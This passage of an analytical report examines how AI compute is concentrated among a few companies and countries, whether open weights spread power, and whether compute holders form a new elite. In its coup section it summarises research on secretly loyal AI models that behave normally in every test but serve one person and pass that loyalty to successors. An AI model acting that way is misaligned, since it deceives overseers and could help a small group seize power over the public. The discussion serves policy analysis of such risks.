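The estimate for OpenAI is based on the electrical capacity the company has published for its data centres. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wider because Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and don't say how they divide the chips between these uses and AI development.

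The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million sold were already running. If it takes three months to install a chip, about 16 million were in use and the five had 38 percent. If it takes six months, about 12 million were in use and they had 51 percent. Epoch AI thinks they probably had less than half. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics account for some of the rest.

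Ownership figures can make access to computing power look more or less concentrated than it is. Anthropic owns almost no chips but is one of the largest users. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Musk's company had built for itself, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips make access look more dispersed, but TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* reports that Microsoft and Google are among their biggest customers.

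### The divide between countries

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched public sources for AI clusters with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest cluster at the time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the clusters they found, and China had 15 percent. The American clusters were equivalent to 850,000 H100 chips, 17 times the European Union's 50,000.

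The researchers estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so one large cluster could change the shares noticeably. The data show China's share rising from 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022 and then falling, but the researchers are unsure whether this really happened.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), an Oxford study by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, examined where people can rent AI chips from nine public cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the companies' 225 cloud regions, or groups of connected data centres, had AI chips. The regions with chips were in 33 countries, though some news reports said 32. Only 24 countries had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only country in South America where these companies rented out AI chips,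 and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

By this measure the EU, with 27 regions, was slightly ahead of the United States, with 26. But a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out smaller local clouds and clusters that companies keep for their own use. It is a good guide to where customers can rent chips close to home, but not to how many chips a country has.

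China's share is even smaller when Epoch AI counts computing power by owner, at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips alone are unlikely to raise it much, since the middle estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips, less than 1 percent of the world total. Foreign rentals could matter more, at least until the November rule takes full effect.

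A country can also have data centres that foreign companies run. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. Another 36 percent of the investment was in projects with no identified operator, so the American share could be as high as 84 percent. The operator's nationality matters because American law can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad.

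Poor countries have very little compute of any kind. According to the World Bank, low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to other companies in June 2025. They could use data centres elsewhere, but in 2023 they bought almost none of the cloud services that the United States exported, while high-income countries bought 84 percent. Building data centres in poor countries may therefore not be enough if few people there can pay to use them.

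Some companies and governments are still trying to build their own computing capacity. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* describes a $500 million plan by Cassava Technologies for five data centres in Africa. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus supercomputer at $7 billion, fourteen times as much. The Decoder reports that Cassava expects to meet only a fraction of the continent's needs.

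### Spending and prices

The largest owners of computing power are still buying much more of it. Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. Amazon spent even more, but a large part of that went on warehouses and other buildings for its retail business. The companies' spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year, and they told investors to expect similar growth in 2026.

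In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the industry's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the five largest owners' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep building at that rate.

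The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. At that price, a university with a fixed budget gets about 23 percent fewer chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that the largest buyers pay Nvidia less per chip than the average customer does, which would give them some protection.

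### Is concentration rising?

Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. This trend may be slowing, since Nvidia said that sales to its other data-centre customers grew faster than sales to the five largest in the quarter to January 2026. But one quarter is not much evidence, and Nvidia's sales don't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

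Custom AI chips are making chip design less concentrated. Google's own designs already provide as much computing power as almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, about a fifth of the world total. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have chip programmes too. Nvidia therefore faces more competition, but mostly from companies that already own a large share of the chips. This competition also doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on TSMC, which makes Microsoft's latest chip.

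OpenAI and Anthropic are probably increasing their share of use. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen if the two together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is then

20 percent × (4/3)^t

which comes to 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. This is not a forecast, because growth that fast would soon require far more chips than the industry now makes. New capacity has been growing more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year compared with roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

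### Universities and public computers

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the computing capacity that Pilz and colleagues found. The leading machine was Summit, a $200 million computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that served many fields of science. By 2025 the public share had fallen to about 15 percent, and companies owned about 80 percent. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year for the leading company machines and 1.9-fold for the leading public ones, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years.

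The real public share is probably well below 15 percent, because governments usually announce their machines and companies often don't. Pilz and colleagues found about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 170,000 were public. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had nearly 7 million at the start of 2025. If Pilz and colleagues found every public machine, the public share was only roughly 2.5 percent.

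The difference is also large for individual researchers. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which is $600,000 over 250 working days. A daily budget of $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for 24 hours at $2 an hour each. In a university group of six with $100,000 a year for computing, each member could spend about $17,000 a year, or one thirty-sixth as much as the OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, but the university has to pay market prices.

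Public programmes try to narrow this gap. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the US National AI Research Resource and the European EuroHPC programme as ways to share publicly funded compute. The task force that planned the US programme proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is equivalent to $2.6 billion every 19 days.

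*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol, among Britain's scientific computers. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI was using about 320 times that much compute at the end of 2025.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories, which would combine public and private money, are much larger. The European Commission said in 2025 that each would have around 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip has the computing power of two and a half H100s, one gigafactory would have five times the capacity that Pilz and colleagues found in the whole EU, but a twentieth of what Google owned at the end of 2025. Google will own far more by the time the gigafactory opens.

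A public machine can still train a large model if one project gets enough of its computing time. At the speed in the earlier training example, all of Isambard-AI's chips together could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 53 days. Other researchers could not use the machine during that time. The project would also need compute for experiments and other preparation, which can take far more than the final training run.

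## Does open release spread power?

A university that could never afford a large training run can still download a model that someone else trained. Supporters of open release therefore hope that it will make up for the concentration of chips. But Bostrom pointed out in 2016 that when every developer has the same ideas, those with more hardware still have an advantage.

### Equal algorithms, unequal hardware

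Developers would also differ in the data they had, but Bostrom found the effect of this hard to judge because some important data sets were public and others private. It was clearer that openness would give more influence to whoever had compute.

He did not mean this as an objection to openness. He thought compute was "fairly widely distributed", including between countries. It could be bought, and governments could control it to some extent, whereas one small team might find a breakthrough in algorithms by luck. He considered a single company more likely to find a decisive algorithm than to get a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's compute. People who would rather see control of advanced AI shared among existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens, in proportion to their current wealth and power, might therefore prefer that it depend on hardware. This is a conservative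 argument for openness, because openness would leave power roughly where it was.

Bostrom also saw an effect in the other direction, because secrecy favours large groups. In his model of duplicated effort, where an AI system needs k ideas and each researcher finds any given one at a rate of r per year, a group of n is more likely than a lone researcher to have them all after y years by a factor of

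((1 − e^(−r·n·y)) ÷ (1 − e^(−r·y)))^k

With r = 0.01, ten years and a group of ten, the results are:

| Ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Group succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 percent | 63 percent | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.09 percent | 25 percent | 293 |
| 5 | 0.0008 percent | 10 percent | 12,900 |

Now suppose the group competes with a hundred people who each work alone. If everyone needs all five ideas and nobody shares, the group is about 130 times as likely to succeed within ten years as the hundred others combined. If four of the ideas are public, each of the 110 researchers is equally likely to find the fifth first, so the group has only a one in eleven chance of finding it first.

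Openness can therefore help small groups, which Bostrom didn't think was necessarily good. He argued that if plenty of hardware already exists and one last idea sets off very rapid progress, openness makes it more likely that a small group gains control of the future. He concluded that openness could strengthen or weaken established powers, depending on whether hardware or ideas turned out to be scarcer.

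The model assumes that all researchers are equally good, that all ideas are equally hard, that a group of a hundred works as smoothly as a group of two, and that no secret ever leaks. Its most important omission today is compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and OpenAI used far more of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other preparation than for the final training of the models it released.

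Compute is easy to add to the formula. If a researcher with ten times as many chips finds ideas ten times as fast, one such researcher counts the same as a group of ten. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so a company with spare chips can in effect add researchers without hiring anyone. With compute included, publishing the first four ideas no longer removes the large developer's advantage. A company with half of all the chips used for research would have a 50% chance of finding the fifth idea first.

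Bostrom's premise that compute is spread around the world is weaker now than when he wrote. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, far more than their share of its wealth. Garrido-Merchán describes the clusters that train frontier models as available to "only a handful of firms and states". Companies restricted by export controls, such as Moonshot, also get less hardware for their money than before. Part of Bostrom's reasoning still holds, because no single company controls most of the compute. Google, the largest owner, has only about a quarter. But a Brazilian official who favoured openness in 2016 because hardware was spread around the world would have much less reason to do so now.

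### The cost of running a downloaded model

Bostrom was writing about published ideas and code. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run it.

The first requirement is memory. A computer stores each parameter as a number with a certain count of bits. Eight bits can represent 256 different values and four bits only 16, so people who compress a model to four bits save half the memory but may lose some accuracy. There are eight bits in a byte, which gives:

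memory in gigabytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (8 × 10^9)

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them. They would cost about $390,000 to buy at $30,000 each, or about $228,000 to rent for a year at $2 an hour each. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven chips, which would cost about $210,000 to buy or $123,000 to rent for a year.

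The same calculation works for actual models. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* gives a range of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek's released models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, gives a figure of 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

| Parameters | Memory at 8 or 4 bits | H100 chips | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
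| 1.5 billion | 1.5 or 0.75 GB | none, a laptop is enough | |
| 671 billion | 671 or 336 GB | 9 or 5 | $270,000 or $150,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 or 500 GB | 13 or 7 | $390,000 or $210,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 2,800 or 1,400 GB | 35 or 18 | $1.05 million or $540,000 |

These are minimum figures. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, and the owner has to pay for electricity, networking and staff. A model that uses only some of its parameters at each step needs less computation but not less memory, because it may need any of the others for the next fragment of text.

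Serving many people at a reasonable speed takes even more chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. If those were H100s at $2 an hour each, they would cost $1.12 million a year. An organisation with 5,000 users would pay $224 per user, while one with 50 would pay $22,400. A ministry or a large bank can therefore afford to run such a model itself, but a village clinic would have to choose a much smaller one or pay someone else to run it.

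Paying a company to run an open model is often better than running it yourself. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* points out that several companies host open models and sell access over the internet, so users don't necessarily need expensive hardware of their own. They pay for what they use, as they would with a closed model.

Building a new frontier model takes far more chips than running a released one. The 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example used 39,000 chips for 90 days, about 600 times as many chips as Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. Open weights therefore spread the use of frontier models much further than the ability to make them.

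### How free models can strengthen large companies

Some critics doubt that open release takes much power away from large companies. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found in *Open (For Business)* that companies often use "open" more as an aspiration or a marketing term than as a technical description. They argue more broadly that a company can become more powerful by giving away part of its technology. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, which Widder co-wrote.

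A company can gain influence by releasing its software tools. Researchers around the world write and train their models in PyTorch, a free software framework that began at Meta. Whoever runs such a framework influences which model designs are easiest to build and which tests people use to compare them. Outsiders' work then fits the company's own systems, and the company can use their improvements without paying for them. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022, which weakens the example a little, though the foundation's first board came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD.

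Cloud companies can also benefit from open release, because a free model still needs chips, and most people who want to run a large one have to rent them. Bostrom wrote more generally that a firm can profit from giving something away if it owns a complementary asset, which is something that the giveaway makes more valuable. His example was a software company that gives away its program and sells technical support.

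In AI the complementary asset is compute. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that harmless open models "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". Supplying that compute is a large business for Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed the July letter. Nvidia has also backed Reflection AI, an American open-model developer that raised $2 billion in October 2025 and called itself America's open frontier lab, according to State of AI. Nvidia may simply expect Reflection to make money, but every popular open model also creates demand for chips.

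A government can follow the same strategy. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that China cannot amass hardware as the United States can, so it releases models and lets developers everywhere improve them. It also quotes a commentator named Liang, who says that Chinese products are "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software for programming its chips. Moonshot's efforts to rent Nvidia chips abroad suggest this is exaggerated. But if popular Chinese models run well on Huawei's processors, foreign customers will have a reason to buy those processors.

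The best reply to the critics is that companies compete to host open models. A customer who dislikes one host's prices can move to another without changing the model or repeating all their tests. Closed models offer less protection. Claude is available through several clouds, but Anthropic can withdraw it from all of them.

Users can also change an open model. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, compares AI developers to leading firms in other international industries, which pass some work to suppliers and customers to strengthen their own position. The customers may still learn enough to move into more valuable work. Foster calls the developers' policy "strategic market openness" and expects it to last because companies are competing hard to lead in AI. In this view, even a partly open model can help firms in other countries build skills and cut costs. The paper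 is conceptual and does not estimate how many firms catch up this way.

Some cases are encouraging. Rio de Janeiro's city government built and published its own model, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at MIT made Boltz-1, a fully open biology model that performs as well as the best in its field, according to Smith and colleagues. They also mention that the French government funds core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads. Public money can therefore keep at least some tools out of large companies' control, although scikit-learn is meant for much simpler models than Kimi K3.

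Open release does not spread control of the chips, because many hosts rent from the same few cloud companies. If free models lead people to use more AI, the owners of chips gain customers even as the developers of closed models lose them. Widder and colleagues seem to be right on this point, and the case for open weights is stronger as an argument for independence from a particular developer.

### Who uses open weights

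Three providers handle about 88 percent of US enterprises' production use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Open models therefore seem to have won only a small part of that market so far. The article's author, who works for Reflection, treats the figure as a reason to invest in them. The figure may not include companies that run models on their own machines, so the true share of open models is probably higher.

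Other users have stronger reasons to choose open weights. Some closed services block whole countries, and *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* describes how hospitals and patients in those countries could use a local model instead, if they have the hardware. Scientists want others to be able to repeat an analysis years later, which may be impossible if a company has retired the model. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* warns that the weights alone don't guarantee an identical result, which also depends on software, hardware and settings. The paper doesn't recommend open models for everyone, because closed ones often perform better.

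Governments and banks worry more about who can read their questions or cut them off. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an Indian opinion article, points out that when a ministry builds its work around Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. A Chinese model on Indian hardware avoids this, so the article argues that the cheaper Chinese option may also leave India more independent.

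The export controls on Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 boosted this argument. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Rio published its model a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare calls all three announcements responses to the American policy. The controls surely prompted the advertising, but they cannot be the reason the models existed, because training a frontier model takes longer than a few days.

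The number of people who use open models is much harder to measure than the number who download them. A bank may download a model once for ten thousand employees to use, while an automated test may download the same file every hour. Chinese models' 41 percent share of Hugging Face downloads is therefore a poor measure of how much people rely on them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says the spread of these models might change which countries depend on which, but urges policymakers to find out in detail how people use them.

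### Dependence on the next release

Users effectively own an open model once they download it, but its developer has no obligation to release the next version. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models of September 2026, and all four come from Chinese companies. There are fewer American alternatives. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published in August 2025, were its first open weights since GPT-2, almost six years earlier.

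If the best open developers stopped releasing models, users of open models would fall behind gradually. Open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking ability. After a year without new releases, the gap would grow to 16 to 19 months if closed models kept improving at the same pace. Users could retrain the models they had, but this would probably recover only part of the difference.

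The Chinese government can also stop releases. CNAS notes that in July officials discussed options with developers that went as far as barring public release. The draft export controls from October are milder, but they cover top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Those are the models that foreign users would miss most. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights might be changing.

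The draft exempts online access to restricted models, and AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies would get simplified licences to run their own computing centres overseas. If Beijing later made licences for open release harder to get, it could still allow both. Foreign users would then still have access to good Chinese models, but as customers whom the developer could cut off, a dependence many of them had hoped to avoid.

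A September article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that China once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and it took years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The article argues that free weights similarly get a country started but are useless without chips, data centres and software.

The comparison with Ethiopia's telephone network fits data centres better than weights. Replacing a telephone network means digging up cables and climbing masts, while a company whose software works with several models may be able to switch models in days, though it has to test the new one first. A country that accepts Chinese weights but buys its chips elsewhere is in a better position than Ethiopia was, but that may not be true of a country that gets its weights, chips and cloud services as a package from a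 single supplier.

### Evidence that would settle it

Bostrom claims that openness makes compute decisive. If he is right, developers' compute rankings should predict their models' performance better among those who publish their methods than among those who don't. Kimi K3 counts against this, since Moonshot came close to the frontier with far fewer chips than its American rivals. But distillation may explain part of the model's performance, and there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company can change the result of the comparison.

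To find out whether open weights reduce dependence on the largest owners of compute, researchers would need to know whose chips open models run on. Companies that host the models could report this without revealing anything about their customers. If the five largest owners' chips processed 80 percent of the text that goes through open models, open release would have given users more choice between models without making them less dependent on those five companies. A figure of 30 percent would be good evidence that open release spreads power.

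Comparing hosts' prices with their costs would show how well competition between them works. Researchers can estimate the cost of processing a million tokens with an open model from the rental price of the chips and how fast they run the model. If hosts charge 10 or 20 percent more than that, customers are getting most of the benefit. If they charge three times as much, somebody has more market power than the number of hosts suggests.

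Researchers could treat the weeks when Fable was offline as a natural experiment. They could ask its business customers whether they switched to an open model, how long the change took and whether they switched back. Companies that moved within a day could credibly threaten to leave Anthropic again. If most of them waited, the right to download another model gave them little protection in practice.

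## Are the holders of compute a new elite?

Open weights let people choose between models, but most of those models still run on chips owned by a few companies. The leaders of these companies are few and rich. In the sense that matters for control, they are an elite only if they also have power over others that is out of proportion to their numbers and hard to check or remove.

### Mills's power elite and four tests

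C. Wright Mills, an American sociologist, gave the best-known account of such a group in *The Power Elite* (1956). He thought that power came from holding the top positions in a country's dominant organisations, because the people in them can make decisions with serious consequences for millions who have no say. In 1950s America, those organisations were the large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of the government.

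In Mills's account, these people had factions and personal rivalries, and the membership kept changing. He did not think they were a club or a conspiracy. Their power rested on "the often uneasy coincidence of economic, military, and political power", and they also moved between these fields, as when a general joined a company's board or an executive became secretary of defence. He avoided the term "ruling class" because it assumes that the rich control the government, which he did not want to take for granted.

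He also judged the elite by its members' decisions rather than their characters, because most of them, he wrote, were honourable by the standards of their own circle. This is a useful rule for AI, where the heads of companies talk a great deal about their intentions.

The political scientist Robert Dahl objected in 1958 that Mills had shown only that these people would be very powerful if they acted together. Dahl wanted to see cases in which the supposed elite disagreed with other people and regularly got its way.

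These ideas suggest four tests for the holders of compute:

- Is the position exclusive, or can a newcomer with talent and money get as much compute within a few years?
- Does it last through recessions, new technology and better competitors?
- Does it convert into power over others, in Dahl's sense of winning against opposition?
- Does it escape removal by voters, courts, shareholders and governments?

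A group can pass some of these tests without being an elite. For example, a company could own nearly all the world's cinema projectors for decades without having power over anyone.

### Chips in place of people

The best reason to expect a new elite is that compute can replace skilled labour. Powerful people have always needed the help of others, who can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the commandos ordered to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

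In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle once it outperforms people at most work. They name three risk factors:

- AI systems could be loyal to a single leader. A president or general who replaces officials and soldiers with systems that obey him personally no longer has to persuade anyone to break the law.
- The loyalty could be secret. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in every test but to serve that person when it matters. If the model helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries may later buy them.
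- A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else, and use it for hacking, weapons design, planning and persuasion until they are strong enough to take over.

Compute matters most for exclusive access, because a thief can copy a model's weights but would need a huge number of chips to run a million copies at once. Suppose an AI system needs eight H100s, an invented figure, to do one employee's work. Google's chips, equivalent to about five million H100s, could then do the work of 625,000 employees if the systems ran 40 hours a week, or about 2.6 million if they ran all 168. Google's parent company had about 190,000 human employees at the end of 2025. The owner of a large stock of chips could therefore have a large workforce whose agreement it never needs.

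The arithmetic that supported small groups in the case for secrecy is an argument against them here, because a small group has fewer members who could stop a bad decision. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing to join a plan or reporting it, the chance that everyone goes along is 90 percent for a plan that needs ten people and 0.7 percent for one that needs 500.

AI systems could also refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against this kind of misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share the strongest systems with several institutions. A model that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than human staff. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so nearly all of them could comply, and 500 copies may provide no more independent judgment than one person.

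The argument is about future systems, and nobody has yet staged a coup with AI. A would-be dictator today would still need people with guns, and AI companies still need engineers. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Companies could ignore such a letter more easily if AI took over the employees' jobs.

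Chips alone are also not enough. Oracle owns the equivalent of about a million H100s but has no frontier model, while Anthropic has frontier models but rents its chips. Google has both, so the argument that the holders of compute are a new elite applies most to Google.

### Unreleased models and research agendas

A weak form of exclusive access already exists, because developers can use a model before they release it. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in internet cryptography, and the model behind most of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was for internal use only. A company could also use such a model to plan its lobbying or to write software that competitors can't match. No public evidence shows that a company has used its best model to gain political power, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if one had.

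This advantage is usually short. The best open models trail the best released closed ones by about four months in general ability, so a developer's lead over the public is four months plus however long it withholds the model. That is enough time to find a flaw in an encryption method or win a contract. With models like today's, it is probably too little time to take over a country, but four months could matter much more if AI research became very fast.

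Companies with chips have a lasting influence on research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to about 70 percent in 2020. Academics change what they study without being ordered to, because a university group that can spend $17,000 a year per person on computing will choose questions it can answer within that budget. Developers can also restrict how researchers use their models, as Anthropic does in cryptography.

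Particle physics also depends on a few expensive machines, but panels of scientists usually decide which experiments get time on the large accelerators. An AI company gives its chips to the projects it expects to be useful or profitable, and it doesn't have to explain why it turned others down. Academics can still work on theory, small models and open-weight models, so the companies strongly influence research but don't fully control it.

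### Election spending in 2026

AI companies and their investors have a lot of money, and American law lets them spend it on elections. A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). OpenAI expects to spend that much on compute about every 14 hours.

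The money came from two networks that want different things. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (July 2026) describes this kind of spending as meant to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who push them.

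Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money not go to elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI and came second in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

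The evidence that this was a successful punishment is weak. The network on the losing side spent nearly twice as much as the one on the winning side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's law still takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sataua lists the results of some of these:

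| Race | AI super PAC spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican, from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres | Annie Andrews, Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, from Public First's network | Ricketts |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, from Leading the Future's network; $857,000 for Scott Singer, Republican, from Public First's | Moskowitz |
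| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican, from Leading the Future's network | Sam Forstag, Democrat |

Andrews used the money against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Republicans did badly in many other races that night, so some of these candidates would probably have lost anyway.

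A high success rate would not have proved much either. The AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Giving small sums to likely winners raises a donor's success rate and may make lawmakers more afraid of that donor.

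That fear may still matter, but if a lawmaker drops a bill because of what happened to Bores, the effect won't appear in election results. To detect it, researchers would have to compare how lawmakers voted on AI before and after the June primary and check whether those with difficult primaries ahead changed the most.

Voters were clearer about data centres. On 3 November they backed restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four towns in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, enough to run about 18,000 H100s. Companies can build elsewhere, and the new bans do little about the more than 200 data centres already in Ohio. But chips need land and electricity, which local people can refuse to provide.

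### Rivals, falling prices and debt

People who doubt that a new elite exists can point to disagreements among its supposed members. Nvidia wants to sell chips to nearly everyone, while Anthropic wants stricter limits on sales to China. Google rents chips to Anthropic but also develops competing models. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposite sides in the same primary.

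Factions within an elite would not have surprised Mills, who thought shared interests mattered more. Chipmakers, cloud companies and developers all benefit from cheap electricity and quick permits for data centres. But they disagree on export controls, open weights and state laws, which are among the most important questions of control over AI. On these questions, their disagreements seem stronger than their shared interests.

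Competition also limits what a developer can do with its lead. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Steptoe. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Lawfare puts their 2026 share at roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so these figures are weak evidence about large companies, most of which still use closed models.

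However, this competition is between models. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so chip owners can do well even when developers undercut each other.

Debt is a more serious weakness, because the largest owners' building plans are outgrowing the cash from their operations. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). At a rate of 5 percent, the interest on $300 billion is $15 billion a year. In its November report, the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that then spends the money on its chips, so that trouble at one company spreads to the other.

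OpenAI is more exposed than the cloud companies. In the third quarter it took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Without new money from investors or lenders, it would have to more than double its revenue at the same cost or cut its spending by about half. This gives investors and lenders considerable power over OpenAI, even if they rarely use it in public.

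A crash could remove some of today's companies without spreading power more widely, because somebody would buy their chips cheaply. About a quarter of America's railway mileage was in bankruptcy by 1894. The banker J. P. Morgan reorganised several of the failed companies and gained more influence over the industry. According to Mills, Morgan's interests eventually held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, so they would be in a good position to take over failed AI companies and gain influence in a similar way.

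### The government's power over releases

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule the developers. The main events were:

- On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release.
- On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, three days after Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic took both offline for everyone.
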